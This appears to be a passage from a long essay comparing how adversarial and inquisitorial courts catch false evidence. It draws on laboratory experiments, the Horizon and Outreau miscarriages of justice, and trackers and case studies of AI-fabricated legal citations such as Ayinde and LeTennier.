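The law students with the weaker case bought over 60% more facts than their opponents, which made the case look closer than it was. This unequal search is a problem for Froeb and Kobayashi's argument that one-sided evidence can lead even a naive jury to the right answer. In the accident example, three-quarters of the witnesses favor the plaintiff, and the award comes out right because each side interviews the same number of people, 12.

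Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the losing side's harder search. If the first facts found are unrepresentative, the extra searching partly corrects the sample, whereas neutral lawyers pass the unrepresentative sample on to the judge. If the first facts are representative, however, the extra searching leads the judge to underestimate the stronger case.

When only one of the two lawyers was partisan, however, the skew always favored that lawyer's client, whichever side the evidence favored. A 50–50 split reached the judge as 60–40, 25–75 became about 33–67, and 75–25 became 88–12. The impartial lawyer on the other side did not make up for the lack of a partisan opponent.

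Partisans were also slightly more willing to present facts that hurt their clients when they believed they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues thought that keen partisans might have mistaken some harmful facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel (1977) offered a different explanation in their review of *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker's book on their experiments. Lawyers may volunteer harmful facts if they expect an opponent to reveal them anyway, as defence lawyers do when they ask a client about past convictions before the prosecutor can. If so, an opponent can make people more honest even without exposing anything.

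The experiment did not include a real contest. Some students had no opponent, and the researchers paired lawyers afterwards to work out what a judge would have seen. No judge reached a verdict, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. Every fact that participants could buy was genuine, so there were no fabricated ones to expose.

Diamond and Zeisel also objected that each student had only one case. A busy lawyer who gets bad news about a case may settle it and work on a more promising one instead of investigating further. The finding that partisans search harder when they are losing may therefore not hold for an overworked public defender.

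### Prejudiced judges and coached witnesses

According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker claimed, based on their experiments, that adversarial procedure is better at establishing facts and combating bias. The claim about bias rests largely on a 1972 experiment that used a similar tavern fight.

College students acted as judges. The researchers prejudiced half of them by reading out cases in which violence like the defendant's was mostly unlawful. All the students then heard the same 50 facts, 25 suggesting the defendant had acted lawfully and 25 suggesting he had not. In the adversarial version, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each presented 25 facts. In the inquisitorial version, one person presented all 50.

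The format made no significant difference to students without the prejudice. Prejudiced students were more likely to find the defendant guilty after hearing a single presenter. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people discount what a partisan tells them but are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced.

Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted the results but denied that the experiment compared the two systems. In a typical European trial, as Damaska describes it, the judge has read a file on the case and questions the witnesses, but the students in both versions of the experiment only listened. They also had no evidence to test, because the researchers gave them statements to accept as true, so the exercise was more like hearing closing speeches than hearing witnesses.

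The case also had no correct answer, since there were 25 facts on each side, so a prejudiced student who voted guilty might have been right. The experiment measured resistance to a particular prejudice, which is worth having, but not any of the three outcomes in the van dispute.

Damaska thought both systems could distort evidence. A judge who has read the file starts with a theory and may be too receptive to answers that fit it. But a lawyer who prepares a witness can alter what the witness remembers, because the witness may fill gaps with whatever the lawyer seems to expect and later mistake the additions for real memories.

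Two experiments support the worry about lawyers. Witnesses, 52 in one and 51 in the other, watched a film of a fight, spoke to either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, and testified a week after the film. Those who had spoken to a partisan tended to favor that lawyer's client, and the distortion carried over to people who judged the case from their testimony. But partisans who scored low on a measure of manipulativeness often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. An adversarial procedure can therefore add false evidence to a case even when every witness is trying to be truthful.

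### Experts who may lie

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran an experiment in which people could lie. The 324 participants, all enrolled in undergraduate classes, answered multiple-choice problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. Participants earned 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one.

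A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two participants as "experts" for each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the rest which answer to choose. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every one who got it wrong, while the other had the opposite incentives. Usually 11 participants answered, so each expert could win or lose up to $5.50. Everyone knew that the experts' interests were opposed, but only the experts knew which of them gained from correct answers.

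In some groups, an expert who lied paid a penalty. In others, the experimenter checked the experts' statements and replaced any lies with the correct answer before passing them on. Some groups had both safeguards, and in some the experts could argue, each giving reasons up to three times. The table shows the estimated effects of several of these rules in percentage points. The middle column compares experts' truthfulness with that of opposed experts with no additional rule, and the last column compares participants' answers with the control group's.

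| Rule | Change in how often experts told the truth | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed experts only | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| 50% chance of a check, no penalty | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 penalty if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Certain check, no penalty | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
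| Experts exchange reasons at no cost | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

Participants were 37 percentage points more likely to be right when both experts gave the correct answer, although in theory they should ignore two experts with opposed interests when they cannot tell which one to trust. They seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth. This assumption worked well here because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. One of them always knew the truth and gained from it, so they were unlikely to agree on a false answer. Agreement between two checkers who make the same mistakes would not offer that protection.

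Small penalties worked surprisingly well. An expert who could gain as much as $5.50 by misleading people had a financial reason to risk a $1 fine, but penalties of $1, $5 and $15 did not differ significantly in their effect on honesty. Perhaps students dislike telling a lie that somebody will punish, however small the fine. A lawyer with a valuable case to win might react differently.

Checking without a penalty corrected the record but did not clearly deter lying. Participants did well when a check was certain because the experimenter had already removed the lies. The 21-day grace period in Rule 11 similarly lets a lawyer correct the record and avoid the sanction an opponent has requested. On this evidence, such a rule helps the judge in the current case but may do little to discourage later fabrications.

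The groups in which experts gave reasons come closest to a courtroom argument. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, and the other always told the truth. Giving reasons didn't make either expert more honest, but participants still got far more answers right than the control group, probably because a good reason helped them check the answer for themselves.

How much exchanging reasons helps depends on whether people can follow them. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experiments to compare participants who were good and bad at mathematics, based on SAT scores from 450 to 800. Hearing opposed experts was not enough to bring the weaker group up to the level of the stronger one, but penalties, checks and the exchange of reasons did. Even with reasons, participants did worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and a misrepresented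 case is usually harder for a judge to detect than an invented one.

### Can jurors recognise unsound science?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. It also expressed confidence that cross-examination and opposing evidence could protect juries from unsound science that got past the judge. Psychologists have tested whether these safeguards help jurors tell bad studies from good ones by giving mock jurors testimony about studies with deliberate flaws, such as a missing control group.

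*Expert Evidence*, a summary of this research by the psychologist Margaret Kovera, reports that cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study's methods. Experts did find the flaws when asked to testify against someone whose research was weak. But hearing experts explain the flaws made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general and no better at telling good research from bad.

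In one experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of an expert's research varied. Those who also read testimony from an opposing expert convicted more often, whether or not the opposing expert discussed the research methods. Jurors seem to have reacted more to the disagreement than to the criticism. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three further studies that sought to find out why opposing testimony was an ineffective safeguard.

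General scepticism can make decisions worse. Suppose jurors believe 70% of experts, whether their research is sound or not. A useful criticism might leave them believing 70% of the sound experts but only 30% of the unsound ones. A criticism that makes them distrust everybody might leave them believing 40% of both. If nine experts in ten are sound, jurors judge 66% of experts correctly with no criticism, 70% with the useful criticism and only 42% with the one that spreads distrust. An opponent may still welcome that distrust, because it weakens the other side's evidence even when that evidence is good.

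The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts sometimes, but not always, help jurors see flaws in the evidence. Replacing the jury with a judge may not solve the problem. Hans and Saks (2018) warn in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that judges may also struggle to distinguish sound expert testimony from unsound.

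Robertson and Yokum, in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested a procedure that combines party control with neutral investigation. In this procedure, one side asks an intermediary for an expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side made the request. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. A blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favorable verdict.

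An expert can persuade jurors without helping them reach the right verdict. But a side with a weak case should find it harder to get a favorable opinion from an expert who does not know which side is asking. If so, it is sensible for jurors to give such opinions extra weight, even if they can't assess the science themselves.

The experiments on unsound science are more relevant to misrepresentation than to invented cases, because they test whether jurors understand the science. Jurors need to know what a control group does before they can see why a missing one matters.

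### How far the results carry

The experiments differ in which of the three outcomes they measured.

| Study | Revealing hidden facts | Exposing false statements | Deciding correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Measured |
| Block and Parker | Used cases where the decisive fact stayed hidden | Not measured | Measured how judges divided the money |
| Lind and colleagues | Measured what lawyers found and presented | Not measured | Not measured |
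| Boudreau and McCubbins | Not measured | Measured how often experts lied | Measured |
| Studies summarised by Margaret Kovera | Not measured | Measured whether jurors noticed weak research | Measured reactions to experts, with no known right verdict |

Only some of the experiments compared party-led with judge-led procedure. Boudreau and McCubbins varied the rules for opposed experts, and most of the research on unsound science compared trials with and without an opponent's criticism. Those last two groups of studies show when an opponent is useful, but not whether a neutral investigator would have done better.

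Even the direct comparisons may exaggerate the difference. Diamond and Zeisel complained that some of Thibaut and Walker's inquisitorial procedures were "only parodies of the real world". In European courts, lawyers also suggest evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. A laboratory judge who gets information only by questioning the parties, and decides alone when to stop, lacks that help, so poor results for such a judge might not apply to real inquisitorial courts.

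Using students as participants weakens some results more than others. First-year law students have little practice at finding evidence and may misjudge when to stop looking. Using students matters less for the SAT problems, because each problem has a correct answer and the researchers measured mathematical ability. But the participants who acted as experts on those problems played for a few dollars and were usually replaced before they could build a reputation. Real experts and lawyers may have careers to protect, which should make them more careful, but they may also gain much more by deceiving a court.

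Laboratory experiments also make checking unrealistically easy. Boudreau and McCubbins' experimenter already knew the answer, so a check cost nothing and never failed. An opponent who has to pay someone to look up 20 citations might not do it. Lind and colleagues charged for information, and partisan lawyers with strong cases bought no more of it than neutral lawyers did. This suggests that a confident opponent may not check a weak brief carefully.

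Few researchers have repeated the direct comparisons. Thibaut and Walker ran some of their experiments in France, Germany and England, and students in all three countries preferred the adversarial procedure, as Americans did, but their preference is not evidence that the procedure finds the truth. Economists who ran an experiment on litigation spending, settlement and deterrence in 2022 could name only four earlier experiments that compared the two systems' fact-finding. None of the comparisons described here tested whether an opponent or an investigating judge would find a fabricated document planted by one side.

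## False evidence in adversarial and inquisitorial courts

Real courts regularly deal with false documents and testimony, and they are run by trained lawyers and judges, not students. Nobody has counted the mistakes that adversarial and inquisitorial courts each make, which would be the obvious way to compare them. *The American Advantage* (Gross, 1987) gives reasons to think that such a count may be impossible.

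### Why nobody can count the mistakes

A trial's cost and length are easy to find out, but whether it reached the right answer is almost always unknown, because there is rarely any evidence from outside the trial to judge it by. Mistakes are discovered only when somebody reopens a case, and some countries do this more than others. Suppose one country convicts 100 innocent people and later discovers 20% of these errors, while another convicts 200 and discovers 5%. The second country would have 10 known miscarriages of justice to the first country's 20, even though it convicted twice as many innocent people.

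Courts in different countries also hear different cases. Gross wrote that, by most estimates, at least 90% of American criminal convictions came from plea bargains, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence. German law did not allow plea bargains at the time, and every serious case went to trial. It has since allowed some negotiated judgments. A fair comparison would have to compare German trials with American plea bargains, in which no court hears the evidence. Comparisons of civil courts have the same problem, because most disputes settle or never reach a court.

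Indirect measures such as imprisonment and conviction rates are not much help in comparing the two systems. Richard Lomax, in a report for the charity Toynbee Hall, argued that inquisitorial systems convict a higher share of defendants because they bring fewer weak cases, and that adversarial systems imprison more people. Thomas (2023), in *Which is better*, was unconvinced. In January 2020 England and Wales had 138.8 prisoners per 100,000 people, not far above the European average of 124.0. Poland and several other countries with inquisitorial traditions had higher rates, while Ireland, which has an adversarial system, had only 81.6. A high conviction rate is also ambiguous, because a country could achieve one by convicting more innocent people.

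Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel avoided differences between countries by comparing juries with judges in more than 3,500 American criminal trials. The juries acquitted in 33% of cases, while the trial judges would have acquitted in 17%. But as Gross observed, we can't tell from these rates who was right. Juries may free more innocent defendants than judges would, or just more guilty ones.

It is also unclear what to compare. Sklansky (2009), in *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, found that American judges often treat inquisitorial procedure as the opposite of their own, although lawyers disagree about what makes a system inquisitorial. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025), in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, reject the idea that inquisitorial fact-gathering is what separates Continental civil courts from American ones.

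Individual cases can still show how false evidence got past a court and what exposed it, though not how often this happens.

### Langbein's case for German civil procedure

John Langbein made the best-known argument for giving judges more control in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), where he also called Wigmore's claim about cross-examination an article of faith. He still wanted lawyers involved. As Bryan explains in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure* (2003), Langbein thought Germany struck a better balance between lawyers and judges because lawyers' tactics there obstructed the search for the truth less.

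In a German civil case, each side sets out its version of the facts in writing and names its evidence. The judge works out which disputed point could settle the case and hears the evidence on that point first. If the plaintiff's witnesses to a car accident are unconvincing, the judge can dismiss the claim without hearing the defendant's witnesses or looking into the cost of repairs. The judge questions each witness before the lawyers do and usually dictates a summary of the answers for the record. When the case turns on a technical question, the judge appoints an expert.

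This arrangement offers some protection against false evidence because German lawyers do not rehearse witnesses before the hearing and the court's expert has no client to please. Langbein considered rehearsed testimony less trustworthy, and the laboratory experiments on coached witnesses support his view.

Gross accepted that German courts were cheaper and faster, and thought they were probably more consistent, but a court that makes the same mistake every time is also consistent. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller had warned that an investigator's preliminary diagnosis tends, "quickly and imperceptibly", to become a fixed conclusion. Gross thought the opposite might be just as likely because, unlike a passive judge, one who investigates can test a hunch. People expect good doctors to doubt their first diagnosis, and well-trained judges might doubt theirs too.

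Other critics doubted that German civil judges investigate at all. Bernstein's 1988 paper *Whose Advantage After All?* called the idea a "chimera". The judge can call only witnesses named by a party, and can question them only about the facts that party said they knew. The judge can order an inspection or an expert report without a party's request. But if one side alleges a fact and the other does not dispute it, the judge generally has to accept it, even if the judge believes it is false. German criminal judges have much more freedom, and can disregard a confession and call any evidence they think they need.

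These rules can let fabrications go unchecked. Suppose the seller in the van dispute gives a German civil judge the fake service record, and the buyer does not dispute the repairs it lists. The judge cannot then summon the mechanic to ask whether the repairs were done. Whether anyone looks into the record depends on the opponent, much as it does in an American court.

German courts should be more likely to catch invented law than invented facts. *The German Advantage Revisited*, a 1998 article by the German judge Bohlander, cites the maxim "give me the facts and I will give you the law". The parties do not have to say anything about the law, because finding it is the judge's job. A judge who does this research may notice that a cited decision does not exist, even if the opponent never checks.

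Bohlander's account of daily practice fits neither Langbein's picture nor Bernstein's very well. Judges almost never looked for evidence on their own, and one who did might face a motion for removal for bias. Yet appeal courts insisted that judges tell lawyers what was missing from their cases. In one case, a judge dismissed a claim after a crucial witness said he knew nothing about the dispute. The appeal court sent the case back because the judge should have asked the witness again, and more thoroughly, whether he really knew nothing.

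Lawyers came to rely on this help. Bohlander could not remember any lawyer who had searched for evidence the client did not already know about. A fabrication can get through when the judge waits for the parties to produce evidence and their lawyers wait for the judge to ask for it, because each leaves the checking to the other.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors, also replying to Langbein, worried that a judge who dictates the summary of testimony for the record can nudge a witness's words toward the judge's own view of the case. German law lets witnesses and parties hear the summary and correct it. Bohlander thought this was an adequate safeguard, but noted that witnesses and parties usually waive the right.

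### One expert or two

Germany and the United States differ most clearly in how experts are chosen. In *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation*, Timmerbeil (2003) imagines a patient, Paul, who develops headaches and pains after an appendix operation and sues the hospital. Most doctors use a method that would show the operation caused the pain, and a minority use one that would show it did not. In an American court, Paul hires a doctor from the majority and the hospital hires one from the minority. The jury sees one expert on each side and has to decide which is more convincing.

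Suppose 80% of doctors use one method and it is the right one. A jury that cannot follow the science and picks at random between two opposing experts is right half the time. A German judge who appoints a doctor at random and accepts the report is right 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the judge hears only the minority view and may never learn that most doctors reject it. Parties in Germany can object to an expert or ask for a second one, but the judge can often refuse.

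American judges can also appoint experts, under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the parties can still hire their own. This combination should be better than either method alone, because the parties' experts can look for mistakes in the neutral report. But judges seldom use the rule. Timmerbeil cites a survey in which 81% of federal judges had never appointed an expert and only 8% had done so more than once. The Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts, found that the outcome matched the appointed expert's view in 56 of 58 cases, so a mistake by that expert will probably lead to a wrong verdict.

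Neutral experts also have a reason to please the judge. Bohlander wrote that many German experts make a substantial part of their living from court appointments and want judges to choose them again. He saw this as a reason for them to do excellent work, but it could equally lead them to agree with what the judge already seems to think.

### Forensic testimony at the trials of innocent people

DNA testing gave researchers evidence from outside the trial that a verdict was wrong, which Gross thought was almost always missing. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, studied the American trials of people convicted of serious crimes and later cleared by DNA tests. They identified 156 people whose trials included testimony from forensic analysts and obtained transcripts for 137. The testimony was mostly about blood typing and comparing hairs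 under a microscope.

In about 82 of these trials (60%), analysts for the prosecution gave invalid testimony, with conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them. The problem was too widespread to be explained by a few rogue scientists. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states, according to a summary of the study by the Death Penalty Information Center, an American research organisation.

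Misdescribing a real test result is misrepresentation, while presenting a statistic that has no source is fabrication. The difference can be hard for a jury to see. Suppose a stain contains fluids from both a victim and her attacker, the test detects only blood type B, and the victim has type B. Everything the test detected may have come from her, so the attacker could have almost any type. An analyst who tells the jury that only one man in ten has type B, and that the defendant is one of them, presents a worthless result as strong evidence. A defence lawyer who understood the test could expose the mistake by asking for the victim's blood type.

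Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about the invalid claims and rarely obtained their own experts. In the few cases where someone did challenge the testimony, judges seldom granted relief.

The sample leaves out every trial in which the defence exposed bad science and won an acquittal, so it cannot show what share of invalid testimony cross-examination catches. Nor does it prove that the testimony caused the convictions. But in most of these trials nobody challenged the bad science, even though the defendants stood to lose years of their lives. This failure differs from the one in some of the experiments with mock jurors, where lawyers challenged the science but jurors did not understand the challenge.

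### The Post Office and its computer

Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence usually came from Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting software, which indicated that a branch should have had more money than it did. In many cases the missing money had never existed. A record of a loss that did not happen is a machine fabrication, even when it comes from ordinary software like Horizon rather than AI.

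English law made such records easy to use in court. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly, according to the trade magazine Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

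A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But the evidence of faults in Horizon was in error records that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. Subpostmasters, who could see only their own screens and printouts, could not see that other branches had reported similar problems or that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. They could not get the records without first showing that there was a fault, which they needed the records to do.

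The presumption can also lead a court to misjudge probability. Suppose that in one year a bug creates a large false shortfall in 30 of 10,000 branches, and subpostmasters steal money in 20 others. The software has worked properly in 99.7% of branches, yet in 30 of the 50 branches with a shortfall, the subpostmaster is innocent. A court that hears only about shortfalls needs to know how often a *shortfall* is false, which it cannot learn from the software's overall reliability.

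Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often because the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft, so no court examined Horizon in their cases. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, fought her case. Her lawyers hired a computing expert, asked for more data and tried to have the case stopped when they did not get enough. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, the jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had a strong reason to look for faults in Horizon and an expert to help, but they lacked the records that would have revealed them.

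Adversarial procedure eventually exposed the errors too. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led a group of 555 who sued the Post Office with money from outside investors. Experts on both sides examined Fujitsu's error records. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and severely criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew. The procedure was much like that of the criminal trials, but the challengers now had enough money and access to the evidence.

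In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining subpostmasters' convictions in bulk. By 23 October 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 with quashed convictions, according to a summary of Davies-Jones's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). Other cases are still unresolved. In July, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported delays to a review of about 100 prosecutions that the government's benefits department had brought with the Post Office's support.

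People disagree about how much the presumption is to blame. The Ministry of Justice attributed the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a passage quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing. If that is right, a new rule about computers might not have protected anybody from a prosecutor who hid the faults. The old rule was also easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly.

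But a prosecutor who can win without opening the error records has little reason to open them. Requiring proof would at least have forced the Post Office to call a witness to vouch for Horizon in every contested case, and would have given the defence a reason to demand the records behind the witness's answers. The two explanations are compatible, and reform probably has to address both disclosure and the presumption.

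The government consulted on the presumption between January and April 2025, asking among other things whether to treat the output of specialised software differently from everyday digital evidence such as text messages. Mason, a lawyer who has long campaigned against the presumption, responded with *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The House of Lords later debated an amendment to the rule, after which the minister Lord Stockwood said that work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). Disclosure is being handled separately, and the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out the government's response to two independent reviews.

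A court's own software can be faulty. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions revelations that the English courts service had covered up a bug that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. A judge leading the investigation would still have been working from an incomplete file.

### Outreau and the investigating judge

An investigating judge is supposed to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt and, unlike the Post Office, has no financial stake in the outcome. In 2001 Fabrice Burgaud, a judge in his first post, took charge of a child abuse case in Outreau, in northern France. A couple there had raped their own children. The mother, Myriam Badaoui, accused many other people, including a priest, a bailiff and a taxi driver, and some of the children made similar accusations.

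Seventeen people went on trial in 2004, and another had died in prison awaiting trial. Badaoui admitted in court that she had lied about most of the others, then wavered, and the court convicted ten and acquitted seven. Six of the ten appealed, and a court in Paris acquitted all six in December 2005. Thirteen of the 17 were therefore innocent, and some had spent about three years in custody.

One of the innocent men had already shown how unreliable Badaoui was. Daniel Legrand, then in his early twenties, wrote to the judge from prison claiming to have seen the murder of a little girl. He later explained that he had invented it to expose Badaoui as a liar. She confirmed the murder and added details, which seemed to corroborate his story, although she had only copied it. The police dug for a body and found nothing. Burgaud had the murder investigated separately and continued to rely on Badaoui's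 other accusations.

France's National Assembly held a televised inquiry and published its report in June 2006. The report criticised Burgaud for seeking mainly to confirm the accusations. He rejected defence requests for further checks and confronted suspects with their adult accusers as a group, which made it easy for the accusers to back one another up. Separate meetings might have produced contradictions.

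The inquiry also blamed the people who should have corrected Burgaud. Prosecutors supported the case, and the judges who ruled on detention and reviewed the investigation let it continue. Dozens of judges and prosecutors dealt with the case, mostly by reading the file he had assembled. The inquiry also criticized the experts who assessed the children's credibility, the way adults had interviewed the children, and the press coverage. Fuller's warning about early diagnoses fits the case fairly well, as does Gross's reply that the results depend on how a country selects, trains and supervises its judges.

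The inquiry recommended replacing the lone investigator with panels of judges. Parliament passed a law in 2007 to make this change, postponed it several times and dropped the plan in 2016.

Most French suspects never meet an investigating judge. Jacqueline Hodgson, a British academic who studied French investigations, told a parliamentary committee in 2005 that a prosecutor usually supervises the police, handles tens of cases at once and reviews the file afterwards without leaving the office. Thomas quotes her conclusion that this supervision filters out obviously weak cases but provides "no real guarantee as to the reliability of the evidence gathered". In one area, when suspects arrived at court bloodstained, the prosecutor told the police that this looked bad but did not ask how it had happened. Thomas acknowledges that the research is old and that France has since changed its procedure.

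### Many readers, one file

Burgaud was officially neutral, while the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. But both settled on an explanation early and treated evidence against it as a nuisance. An investigator with no stake in the result has one less reason for bias, but can still be tempted to defend a theory that took months to build.

More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. If ten people check a case independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if all ten read the same file and that file lacks the crucial fact, they are no more likely to find it than one reader. Most of the judges who reviewed Burgaud's work were in this position.

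Experts need both independence and access to the underlying evidence. Misra had an expert but could not get the records. Many of the defendants in Garrett and Neufeld's study had the opposite problem. The laboratory had done real tests, but nobody on the defence side could explain what the results meant. In Outreau, the experts whose opinions carried weight were the court's own, and they assessed children whose stories adults had already influenced.

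In each case the truth came from a source that the original investigators did not control. DNA tests cleared the American prisoners, Fujitsu's error records cleared the subpostmasters, and questioning in open court discredited Badaoui's accusations. Gross suspected that protecting innocent people depends more on the quality of the first police investigation than on the type of trial. These cases support him, because a judge or an opponent who sees only what the investigator chose to collect has little to check it against.

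## Who has caught AI-fabricated citations

An invented court decision should be easier to expose than a hidden error record or a child's false story, because anyone with a legal database can look for it. People have caught invented decisions this way in thousands of cases. The rulings in those cases often show who caught the fabrication, but they can't show how many went undetected.

### How many cases are on record

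Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the best-known public list of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court or tribunal did more than mention AI in passing, and concluded or suggested that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and describes this as a judgment call. The list leaves out fake citations that have no link to AI.

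Each entry is a decision, so a brief with one invented case counts as much as a brief with 20. Not every entry means that a court punished somebody. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer in October, and only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction.

As of October, 1,264 of the list's 2,203 cases dated from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). But the quarterly figures have been falling, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

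The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, so some of this fall may disappear. The list stood at 2,184 on 10 October, so it gained 150 cases in about six weeks. Only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably newly found decisions from earlier quarters.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 in which courts flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. Seven of the decisions dated from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. The count includes fake cases whether or not a chatbot wrote them. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the decisions and did not settle the question in the other 29.

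In 54 of the Canadian decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them. If all 211 fictitious cases come from the other 57 decisions, those decisions average 3.7 each. At the same rate, the 54 would add about 200 more. Macintosh Zheng, who is developing a citation checker, says the published figure is a minimum.

The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) used a much broader definition. It counts any proceeding whose official record notes suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in a party's material, and it lists 520 cases from ten countries between January 2023 and September 2025. The United States accounts for 319 of the cases, Australia for 87 and Canada for 57. Some involve bad reasoning or many irrelevant documents rather than fake citations.

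A barrister's tracker of AI hallucinations and fake citations in the UK reached 100 entries in October 2026, including confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee recalls knowing of only two or three in February 2025.

No public dataset appears to record who first noticed a fabricated citation. Charlotin's has columns for the court, the party, the AI tool, the kind of hallucination and the penalty, but none for the person who caught it. The notes on a case sometimes include this information. For *Mattson & Dostal v. Rosebud Electric Cooperative*, a South Dakota case, Charlotin records that the defendants' reply identified the fictitious cases. Until somebody reads all the decisions to find out who caught the fabrications, the best evidence comes from individual cases.

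### Fakes that opponents caught

Avianca's lawyers were the first to question the invented cases in *Mata*, and a London council's solicitor did the same in the best-known English case. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes the English case in detail.

Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates, so a search for the number alone would have found that decision.

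On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote to Ayinde's lawyers that he could not find the five cases. Two weeks later, after more searches and with a barrister's help, he wrote again that they did not exist. He also pointed out that Forey had misstated the law. Under the Housing Act, a council "may" provide housing during a review, but she had written that it must.

Ayinde's lawyers replied that the errors were cosmetic and said they could correct them before the hearing. They hoped the council was not raising the errors "to avoid undertaking really serious legal research". Two days later the council applied for its wasted costs, and the judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI. The High Court later concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it.

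The original dispute had ended before the hearing because the council had housed Ayinde. If the solicitor had accepted the offer of a correction, there might have been no judgment about the fake citations for a tracker to find.

Forey's papers in a separate case in a county court also cited decisions that do not exist. This time, a barrister standing in for her told the judge. A colleague has less to gain than an opponent from exposing a fake, but may feel a professional duty to do so.

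The High Court summarised *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* in the same judgment. A former solicitor, appealing against being struck off, cited 25 non-existent cases. The regulator pointed them out well before the hearing, but he never withdrew them, and the judge struck out his appeal.

Opposing lawyers also noticed fake citations in two New York cases, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* and a mortgage dispute called *LeTennier*. In *LeTennier*, the lender's lawyers found six invented cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors and then cited more fake cases. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*.

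The lawyers responsible for the fake citations in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *LeTennier* all defended them or played them down at first, so their opponents had to find the fakes and then persist until a judge agreed.

### Fakes that judges caught

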